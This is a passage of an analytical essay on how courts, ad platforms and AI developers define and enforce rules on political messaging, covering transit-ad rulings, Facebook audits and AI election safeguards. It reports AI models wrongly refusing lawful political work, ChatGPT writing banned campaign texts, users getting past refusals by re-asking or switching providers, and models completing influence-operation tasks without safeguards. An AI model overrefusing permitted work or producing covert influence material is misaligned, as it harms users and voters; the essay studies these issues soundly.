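Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, dissented because she wanted to ask Minnesota's highest court for a definitive interpretation of the ban first, which she thought would probably remove the difficult cases. A narrow official definition could have saved much of the rule. SCOTUSblog's *Court strikes down Minnesota ban on “political” apparel at the polls* notes that the Court left states free to ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. In the Congressional Research Service's *From Clamor to Calm*, Brannon (2018) thought the decision might also affect bans on political speech elsewhere.

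### Transit agencies after 2018

The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, wanted to advertise its research on racial disparities in mortgage lending inside buses run by SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit agency. SEPTA refused under standards that banned advertisements that were political or discussed matters of public debate, according to Justia's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2020). The same standards would have allowed a bank to advertise its mortgages in that space.

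At the hearing, the judges asked SEPTA's lawyer which of several hypothetical advertisements the agency would refuse. In a passage of the opinion quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the judges cited the lawyer's answers as evidence that the rule was unclear. They ordered SEPTA to accept the advertisement. SEPTA (2021) then petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the decision conflicted with *Lehman* and that agencies needed discretion to exclude political advertising. The justices did not take the case, so *Lehman* still stands.

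The federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld a Detroit-area bus agency's ban on political advertising in 2012 and struck it down in October 2020, in a dispute over the same advertisement, Courthouse News reported. The agency, SMART, had rejected an advertisement from the American Freedom Defense Initiative, a group hostile to Islam, for a website aimed at people who wanted to leave the religion. The advertisement began "Fatwa on your head?", and SMART considered it political and likely to expose Muslims to scorn. The 2020 ruling came after *Mansky*, and the judges found the ban on "political" advertisements unreasonable for the same reason as the ban on "political" clothing, as Religion Clause's *6th Circuit* (2020) reports. SMART had accepted other advertisements about religion and public issues, including one from atheists, according to Midpage's *Am. Freedom Defense v. Suburban* (2020).

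The same group prompted the rule in Washington, D.C., where the transit authority, WMATA, accepted all kinds of advertisements until 2015. It then received one with a drawing of Muhammad and soon afterwards banned advertisements meant to influence the public on "an issue on which there are varying opinions", according to D.C. Circuit Breaker. A divided appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Ginsburg (2018), found that the ban did not favour any viewpoint but sent the case back for a decision on whether the ban was reasonable in light of *Mansky*.

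WMATA also banned religious advertisements, and it turned down one from the Archdiocese of Washington that showed shepherds under a bright star with the words "Find the Perfect Gift". The same appeals court upheld the refusal, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says Transit Authority Can Refuse to Accept Religious Ads* explains. A department store could presumably have used the same words in an ad for Christmas presents.

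The ban on issue advertisements did not hold up as well. In 2023 WMATA refused two advertisements from WallBuilders, a Texas nonprofit that promotes a Christian account of American history. The group removed almost all the text, leaving pictures and its web address, and WMATA refused again. Courthouse News reported that the agency selling the space then said the problem was the opinions on the group's website. A passenger who saw only the advertisement would not have known why it counted as political.

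WallBuilders' lawyers listed advertisements that WMATA had accepted. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *WallBuilders v. WMATA*, they included calls to get a Covid vaccination and to make hospital prices public, and one for *The Book of Mormon*, a musical that mocks religion. A lawyer from another group on the case told The Washington Times (2024) that WMATA had also run an advertisement calling for term limits for Supreme Court justices. The list comes from one side of the lawsuit, but WMATA's inconsistency helped persuade the judge, who in May 2024 ordered it to run the WallBuilders advertisements. She left the ban on religious advertising in place because the appeals court had already upheld it.

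ACLU of D.C. (2026) told the court that WMATA ran the ads and then rejected more from the same group. WMATA produced a set of "interpretive aids" in November 2024 and argued that they made the rule clear. The group's lawyers asked for a final ruling in January 2026 and had not reported one by August.

Courts in Philadelphia, Cincinnati and Washington all found fault with agencies that tried to exclude public issues in general. None of these rulings stops an agency from refusing a card like Lehman's, which names a candidate.

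### What ordinary people call political

Judges see only the disputes that reach them, but *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* (Sosnovik and Goga, 2021) studies a much larger set of decisions. Volunteers had installed a browser extension from ProPublica, a US news organisation, that collected the ads they saw on Facebook between 2018 and 2020 and let them mark each one as political or not. Nobody told them what "political" meant. The researchers kept 54,600 ads that had at least three votes.

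The volunteers disagreed on whether an ad was political for roughly half of the ads. Facebook also required advertisers to declare political ads, a category that included social issues, and the researchers compared those declarations with the volunteers' votes. A majority of volunteers agreed with the declaration for 83% of the declared ads, and none agreed for 2%.

The volunteers agreed most about advertisements on politicians and elections, and least about those on social issues. Nearly everyone counted Ben & Jerry's call to vote yes on restoring voting rights in Florida as political, although it came from an ice cream company. For an advertisement describing a senator as a "big fan of dogs, donuts, and Minnesotans", about two thirds of the votes were "political". The charity Mercy For Animals had declared an advertisement about suffering on factory farms as political, but no volunteer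 thought it was. In the 1990s, by contrast, Swiss broadcasters refused the film about pig farming as plainly political.

These figures overstate how often people would disagree about advertisements in general. The set contained only advertisements that the advertiser had declared political or at least one volunteer had marked political, so it left out nearly all ordinary ones, such as those for shoes or insurance. Volunteers could also see Facebook's "Paid for by" label, which may have influenced their votes.

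Sosnovik and Goga then trained simple classifiers on different people's labels. Each recognised at least 94% of the advertisements that every volunteer had called political. Two of the classifiers, one trained on advertisers' declarations and the other on the volunteers' majority votes, gave the same label to 97% of those advertisements. They gave the same label to 83% of the advertisements that only a minority of volunteers had called political, so the results for disputed advertisements depended partly on whose labels the classifier had learned from.

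### What Facebook caught and missed

Facebook had to decide whether millions of advertisements were political. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues collected 33.8 million advertisements from July 2020 to February 2021. They did this by checking daily what about 215,000 advertisers were running, all of whom had run at least one political advertisement. The researchers rechecked each advertisement after 14 days to see whether Facebook had taken it down for lacking a political declaration.

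Three of the researchers looked for wrongly flagged advertisements in a random sample of 300 that Facebook had taken down in the United States. Using Facebook's published definition, they found that 55% were not political. Almost a quarter of the sample promoted commercial products or services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a car dealer's invitation to look at its new models and prices. The researchers could not agree about another 23% of the sample. One kind of doubtful case was a photograph of a house for sale that happened to show a candidate's sign in the garden.

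The researchers could find missed advertisements without interpreting the text, because Facebook required politicians and parties to declare everything they ran. They counted about 123,000 undeclared advertisements on pages that clearly belonged to political actors, of which Facebook caught 4.9%. In the United States, political actors declared nearly all their advertisements and fewer than 1% were missed, compared with between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia.

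The audit does not cover the checks Facebook makes before advertisements run, because the researchers could not see what it stopped at that stage. The company reported rejecting about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the 2020 election because the advertiser had not completed its authorisation process. The audit therefore measures how well Facebook corrected errors that got past its first check. These are probably the harder cases, although a car dealer's advertisement is easy to classify.

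The audit also showed how much Facebook depended on honest declarations. After the November 2020 election, Facebook paused political advertising in the United States. During the pause, more than a thousand pages that had previously declared all their advertisements as political ran about 71,000 undeclared ones. The pause stopped honest campaigns from advertising, but campaigns that no longer declared their advertisements could often continue.

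Smaller audits found related problems. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) describes a system that found undeclared political advertisements during Brazil's 2018 election. Some carried the disclaimer that Brazilian election law requires, so their sponsors had publicly identified them as political without declaring them to Facebook. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), researchers tried to place advertisements for things like Veterans Day events and national parks before the 2018 US midterms. Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238, while Google blocked none. Google may have been more accurate, or it may hardly have been enforcing its policy.

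### Newer audits in Europe

A second large study suggests that Facebook's results in 2020 were not unusual. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) covered 16 countries, using data that Meta had to provide under EU law. More than 60% of the ads that Meta moderated as political fell outside its own guidelines, and it moderated only about 7.7% of the political ads that advertisers had not declared.

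Meta now refuses political advertising in the EU, so misclassifying an ad there affects whether it runs, not only whether it carries a label. *The Houdini Ads*, by Krekó and Molnár, describes how a group linked to Hungary's government promoted one video in 30 nearly identical advertisements. Meta eventually classified 21 as political and nine as not. The group also paid to promote a cartoon in which a fox warns animals along the Tisza river about a property tax. Hungarians would recognise the reference to the opposition party TISZA, but the cartoon never names it as a party, and Meta allowed the ad.

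Meta's ban also blocked advertisements from legitimate publishers. After it began, Meta at first approved none of the advertisements from the Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*. It later accepted most of those about Croatian and European politics but rejected the ones about President Trump's threats towards Greenland. Meanwhile, 14 candidates from Hungary's governing party placed 181 advertisements in January 2026, and Meta removed 19 of them.

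Before the parliamentary election of May 2026, researchers in Cyprus searched the advertising archives of Meta, TikTok and Google for the names of 753 candidates and their parties. All three companies ban political advertisements, but Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports that the researchers found at least 2,457 on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok. On Google they found 15, all from one advertiser. Google verifies the identity of the account holder, whereas Meta seemed to examine the content of each advertisement without checking whether the buyer was a candidate. In this case, information about the sender was much more useful than a close reading of the text.

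But senders can hide their identities. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* identified five anonymous operations that placed more than 450 political advertisements in the final weeks of the campaign.

### What a reviewer can check

The court cases and audits suggest sorting a message's features by what it takes to check them. The table does this for the features that matter most in the rules so far.

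| Feature | What a reviewer needs | Rule that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Offers something for sale | The text | US commercial speech, in its narrowest definition |
| Asks for a vote | The text | US express advocacy |
| Asks people to contact a legislator | The text | US lobbying rules for charities |
| Names a candidate | The text and a list of candidates | US electioneering communications |
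| Appears close to an election | The date and place of sending | US electioneering communications |
| Comes from a party or a hidden sponsor | Facts about the sender | EU political advertising; Anthropic's ban on concealed sponsors |
| Runs as a paid advertisement | Facts about payment | Meta's and Google's advertising rules |
| Targets people using personal data | The sender's data and mailing list | EU consent rules; OpenAI's campaigning rule |
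| Goes out in bulk | The number of versions and recipients | OpenAI's campaigning rule |
| Implies support for a candidate | A judgment of purpose or effect | OpenAI's campaigning rule |
| Tries to influence opinion on a public issue | A judgment of purpose, and knowledge of the controversy | British broadcasting ban; WMATA's ban |

Even features in the text can be misread. Software that matches words may flag a shop called Mayors as political, as Facebook's probably did, and may miss indirect political references, such as a nickname or a fox on the Tisza. A modern language model would make fewer of these mistakes than the classifiers of 2020, because it can usually distinguish a shop's name from a reference to a mayor.

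A model could keep the "mental index" of every candidate's positions that Roberts thought no election official could manage. That would remove the practical objection to Minnesota's rule, but the index would still be too broad. Candidates take positions on schools, hospitals, farming and energy, so a model that applied it would classify much of ordinary conversation as political. And if people disagree about whether a charity's appeal is political, a better model can only apply one group's answer more consistently.

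Facts about the sender or audience are often easy to establish with the right records. An advertising platform has a payment account and knows how many people saw the advertisement, and a postal service can count envelopes. A chatbot's developer has to take the user's word for most such facts.

People disagree most when they judge purpose, and more information doesn't always settle the disagreement. WMATA knew who WallBuilders were and had read their website, but a judge still found that the agency had no workable standard.

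### The six messages

Anyone can tell from the text alone that the heat-pump maker's "Order today" (Message 1) is an offer of sale, and WMATA would have no reason to refuse it.

"Tell your senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit" (Message 2) asks people to press an official, which is also clear from the text. But it names no candidate, party or ballot question, so it falls outside the three categories that Roberts considered clear. WMATA's ban on issue advertisements would probably cover it. A reviewer could not tell from the text whether the heat-pump maker or a homeowner wrote it.

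The gas utility's "Our pipes are the safest in the country" (Message 3) looks like ordinary advertising unless the reviewer has read the press criticism. Two careful reviewers could disagree because only one of them follows the news.

People would probably disagree most about Message 4, "Gas heating makes children ill." On some subjects, including health, Sosnovik and Goga's volunteers often did not consider an ad political even when the advertiser did. To connect the message with the vote on banning gas in new homes, a reviewer has to know where and when the charity is sending it, and even then has to decide what the charity is trying to do.

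A reviewer with a list of candidates can see that Message 5 names one, Senator Marsh. If the reviewer also knows the date and the medium, they can apply a rule about naming candidates, such as the one for electioneering communications. To apply a rule about campaigning, they must also judge why the charity wants people to call her.

Anyone who reads "Vote Marsh out" (Message 6) can see that it is political. But OpenAI objects most to the campaign tailoring 5,000 versions to individual readers, and a person who sees one copy can't know the others exist.

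## How well are the AI rules enforced, and who bears the errors?

AI developers enforce their political rules unevenly. Reporters and researchers have repeatedly got ChatGPT to write campaign messages that OpenAI prohibits, and some campaigns have disclosed that they use it for advertising. Anthropic's figures suggest that few people break its election rules, but they can't include breaches that nobody detected. Blocking permitted work gets less attention but may be a more common error, because when breaches are very rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags people who broke no rule.

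### What outsiders found in ChatGPT

In August 2023 the Washington Post got ChatGPT to write a targeted pitch for Donald Trump despite OpenAI's ban. After OpenAI restated the ban in January 2024, the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that works on internet policy, made personalised campaign ads in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription. Mozilla concluded that OpenAI did not seem to enforce the policy.

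The Post tried again in the summer of 2026, according to the extracts on Slashdot. Its reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office. In late July and early August, the chatbot wrote several. About a month later, it refused the same prompt and offered to help with general fundraising language instead. ChatGPT also wrote the reporters an email soliciting donations for a specific candidate, then refused the identical request later the same day.

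Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request near the edge of a rule can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This is a more likely explanation for why the answer to the fundraising request changed within a day than OpenAI tightening its safeguards between the two attempts. A handful of prompts can show that enforcement is inconsistent, but not how often it fails.

It is also unclear which answer about the donation email was the mistake. OpenAI defines campaigning as "scaled" messaging, and a single email may not count as scaled, so the refusal could have been a false positive. The texts aimed at mothers were closer to a clear breach because OpenAI bars tailoring campaign messages to segments of the public.

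### What campaigns disclosed

Campaign finance filings record what campaigns paid for and sometimes why. Of the 39 candidates for Congress who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, two said they used it for advertising. Another candidate disclosed using AI to draft and personalise political messages or to create synthetic media, but did not name the software. About 30 political action committees and parties also reported payments to OpenAI. The Republican National Committee paid the most, roughly $9,700.

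These records probably understate the use of ChatGPT. If a volunteer drafts emails on a personal account, or a consultant uses the firm's subscription, the candidate's filing may not mention OpenAI. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts but won't admit it. Campaigns also have a reason to stay quiet that is unrelated to OpenAI, because voters are less likely to trust a message if they know AI generated it.

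A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants found that 57% of consultants used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. They used it mainly for internal tasks, which OpenAI permits, so heavy use doesn't by itself mean many breaches.

Whether a campaign breaks a rule by using AI to contact voters may depend on which company supplies the AI. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns experimented with AI texting before the midterms to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. OpenAI prohibits such texts, but Anthropic allows them if the campaign doesn't conceal that they are automated.

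### What Anthropic's tests measure

The 600-prompt test in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) is useful because half the prompts are legitimate, so a model that refused everything about politics would score only 50%.

A model with a perfect score, such as Claude Opus 4.7, could still make many errors in everyday use. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 500. It would have about a 55% chance (0.998^300) of making no mistakes on the 300 legitimate prompts that make up half the test, but it would still refuse about 2,000 of every million legitimate requests.

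Claude did worse in longer tests of influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion through fake people or invented material. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, where a user works towards such an operation step by step, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. These cases are harder because each request may look innocent alone. Developers would have the same difficulty with a campaign that asks for one tailored letter at a time.

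Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without a person prompting each step. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, two models completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The gap suggests that the safeguards block much of what the models could otherwise do, and that someone using an equally capable model without safeguards could get similar results.

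### What the companies found in real use

Developers write the test prompts themselves, so actual conversations are a better guide to how often people break the rules. Anthropic found violations in about 0.002% of conversations in its October 2026 sample, which is about five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. The number would be lower if the sample included other countries and the percentage refers only to American conversations.

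Five violations are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A sample of this size could easily have contained two or eleven by chance, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 150,000 conversations to one in 21,000. Violations would be rare even at the higher rate.

Unlike a count of banned accounts, a sample presumably includes conversations that Anthropic's safeguards never flagged. But whoever or whatever sorts the sample has to recognise a violation from the conversation alone. A letter to a newspaper in the voice of a retired nurse could be part of a novel, a nurse's own opinion or one of fifty fakes that a gas company ordered. The last would break Anthropic's rules, but the evidence is outside the chat.

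The October figure also depends on the rules that applied then. Anthropic still prohibited campaigns from tailoring messages to individual voters but dropped that ban a month later, so a request that counted as a violation in October might be permitted now. OpenAI's stricter rule would produce a different rate from the same conversations. A low rate can therefore mean that users behave well or that the developer forbids little.

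After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse "remained rare". On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on the consumer app touched on politics, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, compared with 0.51% about elections in the October sample. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood.

OpenAI ran an Election Operations Center for the midterms, which news outlets called a war room. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that it would stay open until all votes were counted. Its staff were to watch for misinformation and misuse of OpenAI's products. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) added that the company wanted to prevent its models from acting in a rogue way. The center shows that OpenAI assigned people to the problem, which is weaker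 evidence than a measurement of what they caught or missed.

OpenAI publishes reports on particular bans, and these mostly concern deception. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote social media comments claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. That is an ordinary political argument, and OpenAI called the debate legitimate, but it banned the accounts because they seemed to belong to a covert operation.

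In August OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The company's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that an investigation into AI-generated posts led to a website with copied academic work and uncovered efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. The operation seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Cases like these show that investigators can find hidden networks when they follow leads outside the chatbot, but they are little evidence of how OpenAI treats a charity that sends too many emails about a senator.

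### Why outsiders cannot check the figures

Estimating how many violations a developer misses would require examining a random sample of conversations, ideally with evidence about how users distributed the results. Only the developers hold those conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of labs, and that the labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions.

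Anthropic responded with a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data and reviewed the results for quality, privacy and safety before sharing them with the groups. The pilot left out business and API customers, which likely include organisations that automate mailings.

Outside researchers can do some work with published data. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released from April and May 2026 to compare states that held primaries in May with states that did not. The researchers could track individual political topics by state, but a conversation's topic doesn't show whether it broke a rule. They found a recent Google report on the use of Gemini too coarse to separate out political uses.

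In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) noted that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations did not mention any campaign that used Google's own generative AI. This could mean that Google's models attract little such misuse, that Google hadn't detected it, or that Google reported it elsewhere.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A worked example shows how a classifier performs when violations are rare. The violation rate comes from Anthropic's sample, but the classifier's error rates are assumptions.

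Suppose a classifier checks 1,000,000 conversations, of which 20 break the election rules. It catches 95% of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest:

- It correctly flags 95% of 20, which is 19 conversations, and misses one.
- It wrongly flags 0.2% of 999,980, which is about 2,000 conversations.

The classifier judges 99.8% of conversations correctly, but fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in every 50,000 innocent conversations.

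A developer can reduce wrong flags by first selecting conversations on the relevant subject. The table uses the shares from Anthropic's October sample and assumes that all 20 violations fall within the selected group.

| Conversations checked | Number | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 19 | About 2,000 | 0.9% |
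| Politics, policy and social issues | 57,500 | 19 | About 115 | 14% |
| Elections and voting | 5,100 | 19 | About 10 | 65% |

Narrowing the search misses violations that do not look political, such as a request for fifty letters from invented residents about a gas pipe. It also concentrates the errors on people who talk about elections. On Election Day, when at least 50,000 in a million conversations concerned elections or voting, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A user wrongly flagged for asking about a polling place that day would have the least time to find the answer elsewhere.

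Developers can also have people or a stronger model review each flag. If these reviewers decided 95% of cases correctly, they would confirm about 18 of the 19 real violations but also uphold about 100 of the 2,000 wrong flags. The developer would still act against more than five innocent users for every violator.

The harm a wrong flag does depends on what follows it. A brief look by a reviewer may do no harm beyond some loss of privacy, while a refusal wastes the user's time and a ban can stop an organisation's work. OpenAI has a milder option for images. According to WPXI, if someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of something like long queues at a polling station, it can make a cartoon instead. The cartoon would still be useful to a teacher preparing a lesson, but it is unlikely to fool voters. There is no obvious equivalent for text, because changing how a persuasive letter looks doesn't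 make it less persuasive.

### Who pays when lawful work is blocked

A false positive does the least harm when the user has other ways to do the work. A Senate campaign with a paid copywriter can write its own email if a chatbot refuses. A charity with one part-time employee may send the email late or not at all, and so may a school board candidate who relies on two volunteers, even though the developer has treated both campaigns identically.

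Enforcement errors can also affect election officials and voters. Anthropic's old ban on political targeting covered officials' notices to voters whose ballots needed correcting. If a safeguard had blocked such a notice, the official would have lost some time, but the voter might never have learned about a missing signature, and their ballot might not have been counted.

The old ban also hindered voter information in several languages, so it could have harmed people who don't read English well. They may also face more classifier errors, because software trained mostly on English can misread other languages. Anthropic based its 600 prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, but it reported only overall scores, not scores by language. A model could score very well overall and still refuse many legitimate requests in a language that made up a small part of the test.

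Voters lose information if a developer's model refuses to discuss elections at all. Anthropic found that users asked Claude for advice on how to vote far more often in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, than in prominent ones. Other information about those contests is often scarce, so a refusal matters more than it would in a race for governor.

Developers have some reason to avoid refusing too much. Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure political bias. When he tried Google's products in June 2026, Gemini and AI Mode answered election questions, while the default search still left out AI-written answers. The bias measures concern answers to questions, though, and a model can discuss every candidate fairly while refusing to write a lawful campaign email.

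### Who pays when forbidden work gets through

Who a false negative harms depends on what kind of rule the developer has. When a model writes messages for fake citizens, readers are deceived about who is speaking, and the politicians or companies the messages attack have to answer critics who don't exist.

When a rule bans even honest AI-written campaign emails, breaking it does little harm to the voters who receive them. It mainly hurts rival campaigns that obeyed the rule, because they paid people to do work that their opponent got from ChatGPT in minutes. A loosely enforced ban on using AI for political campaigning therefore partly penalizes the campaigns that follow it.

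Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant and former Meta executive, told the Post that a campaign could be at a "huge disadvantage" without AI in the material voters see. She said people on the left were asking why they should hold back if the right does not. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for trends. Many Democratic operatives were warier, partly because of privacy risks. Developers' rules did not create this difference, since the Democrats' caution was mostly their own choice. But a ban could widen it if the more cautious campaigns also read the usage policy more carefully.

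There is little evidence so far that forbidden AI content has changed a US election. The Post acknowledged that election deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) had been quickly debunked or had gained little traction. The Russian operation also drew only small audiences. But the known cases are the ones that somebody caught, and a successful operation would be harder to find. More than 30 states limit how politicians can use deepfakes, though they often lack the resources to enforce these laws.

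### Who can go around a ban

Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s 2024 presidential campaign shows how easily a campaign can switch AI providers. OpenAI suspended the campaign's chatbot, which imitated the candidate for voters, as it had suspended the one that imitated Dean Phillips. According to the Social Science Research Council, Kennedy's chatbot returned after switching to another model provider. The ban somewhat inconvenienced the campaign, but voters ended up with much the same bot.

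A campaign that can pay for technical help can move to a supplier with looser rules or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer can check the requests. It can also hire a vendor to choose the model, in which case the campaign may never learn which model wrote its letters. Bernard found in June 2026 that xAI had no clear election policies, while Perplexity, an AI search company, prohibited use for political campaigns.

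Consultants also expected campaigns to leave more AI-generated material to super PACs, much as they already do with negative advertising. This protects the candidate's reputation, because voters who dislike the material may not blame the candidate for it. Super PACs are still subject to OpenAI's restriction, which applies to every user.

A volunteer can evade the rule on a small scale by asking again, as the Post's donation email shows. Someone who opens a new chat after a refusal may get the whole email, which puts people who accept the refusal in good faith at a disadvantage. Asking again is much less useful for producing 5,000 letters, because so many repeated attempts may attract attention.

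Developers have some ways to monitor customers who buy access through resellers. In 2024 Anthropic said it worked with Amazon and Google, which resell access to Claude, to detect election-related harm on their platforms. It also audited how customers used its own API. These checks would not cover a customer who had switched to another developer's model.

### Notice and appeal

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user at least knows. ChatGPT's reply to the Post's reporters identified the part of their request that led to the refusal, so they could have rewritten it without the targeting. It is harder for users to tell what happened when a reply is merely worse than usual or when a business's own software hides the model's explanation. A charity that writes its newsletter through another company's service might see only an error message.

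Anthropic's figures on ban appeals, which cover all subjects, give a rough idea of how often it bans people by mistake. It issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, and received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans.

If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, the only mistakes would be the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned, about 0.4% of the total. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans, about one in ten, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably well below 1.2 million, because spammers and people with fake accounts have little reason to appeal. But some honest users don't appeal either, especially if they can open an account with another company.

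Appeals over political work also have to be quick, because a decision two weeks later is no help to a campaign that loses its account a week before an election. Anthropic publishes the number of appeals but not how long they take. It could report election cases separately, which would show whether its political rules produce more mistakes than its rules on fraud or unsupported countries.

A person who thinks a developer has treated them unfairly will struggle to prove it. WallBuilders, the nonprofit whose ads Washington's transit authority refused, could point to ads for other causes on the agency's buses, but an AI user can't see which emails a model has written for other people. The Post found that ChatGPT was inconsistent only by sending the same request more than once. The EU's Digital Services Act offers some help. Under it, Anthropic publishes reports on moderation and complaint handling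 for some features of its consumer app. An American charity with a blocked account has no comparable public record.

### The six messages

A safeguard is unlikely to block the heat-pump maker's "Order today" message (Message 1). It is more likely to err by letting the message through when the claim about heating bills is false, since a chatbot's developer doesn't test heat pumps, and buyers would bear that error.

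OpenAI bans lobbying without defining it, so the user can't be sure whether the policy allows "Tell your senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit" (Message 2), and the model has no clear rule to apply. The heat-pump maker may read the policy and hold back, while a rival trade group that never read it sends a million copies. If someone has a model write the same appeal in the names of a thousand invented homeowners, the senator's staff have to sort the real letters from the fake ones.

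The gas utility's "Our pipes are the safest in the country" (Message 3) also looks harmless in a single chat. If the utility spreads the claim through websites that seem independent, a developer would probably notice only through an investigation like OpenAI's into the Burke Institute.

The health charity that wrote "Gas heating makes children ill" (Message 4) could easily become a false positive. Suppose it asks for twenty versions, in several languages, a week before a town votes on banning gas in new homes. This is a coordinated campaign, but it may be entirely honest. If it is honest and a classifier flags it, the error harms both the charity and the parents who would have read the Spanish or Vietnamese version.

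Message 5, "Senator Marsh voted to keep gas heating. Call her and ask why", resembles the Post's donation email. ChatGPT might write it once and refuse the same request later that day. After a refusal, a large advocacy group would have staff to try again or write the message themselves.

The campaign that wants 5,000 versions of its "Vote Marsh out" letter (Message 6) would be easy to catch if it asked for all of them at once. But it has more ways around OpenAI's ban than the charity does, and if it evaded the ban, Marsh's opponents who obey it would be at a disadvantage. Anthropic's current rules let the campaign send the letters lawfully and openly, so the error to worry about there is a wrongful refusal.

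## Is there a good reason to limit political persuasion more than commercial persuasion?

OpenAI forbids lobbying and mass campaign messages with its models and allows most advertising, while US courts protect political speech more than advertising. The two positions don't necessarily conflict. Courts are suspicious of rules on political speech partly because the officials who write them could use them against critics and rivals. An AI company doesn't hold office, so that worry applies to it less directly. But the company still needs a reason to refuse to write a candidate's mass email when it would write the same kind for a shop.

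### A company's right to choose

US law gives private companies wide freedom to decide what they help people say. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public access television channels. The nonprofit suspended two producers after airing their film criticising it, and they argued that the First Amendment applied to the nonprofit as it would to the city. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, because "merely hosting speech by others" does not turn a private organisation into an arm of the government.

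Companies also have their own speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared a platform that selects and arranges posts to a newspaper editor, and said a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of opinions.

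A chatbot that drafts an email fits this reasoning less well. People who read a social media feed see a selection the platform made, while people who get a campaign email see the campaign's name and usually don't know which model wrote the text. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion in *Moody* that the First Amendment analysis might change if a platform let an AI tool decide what to remove. Courts have not settled whether a model's refusal to write something is its developer's speech.

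Even if AI companies have a legal right to refuse political work, that right doesn't justify refusing it. Users can still ask for a justification, especially since a handful of companies make the leading models. For now, a campaign that OpenAI turns away can use Claude, Gemini or a model that it runs on its own computers. The objection to such refusals would be much stronger if the largest developers all adopted the same restriction, as Google and Meta did when they both stopped carrying political ads in the EU.

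### Votes can't be returned

Unlike most purchases, an election result binds everyone for years, including the people the advertising didn't fool. Someone who regrets buying a kettle can return it, and a bad kettle affects only one household.

Persuading voters is the purpose of a campaign. Massachusetts once barred banks and other companies from spending to influence most referendums, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the chance that advocacy might persuade voters was "hardly a reason to suppress it". The high stakes of elections also make restrictions on political speech more harmful. If a kettle maker can't advertise, some people will buy a worse kettle, but if a candidate can't reach voters, a district may elect someone it would otherwise have rejected.

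The finality of elections also doesn't explain some of OpenAI's restrictions. It offers little support for a ban on lobbying, because a senator who receives a letter still has to decide what to do. Some purchases, however, are very hard to undo. A person who moves their pension into a bad fund may never get the money back. A rule against irreversible harm would therefore cover some advertising and leave out much political persuasion.

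### How well AI persuades

Another argument is that AI is unusually persuasive, so voters need protection from it that they don't need from leaflets. Researchers have thoroughly tested whether AI is unusually persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

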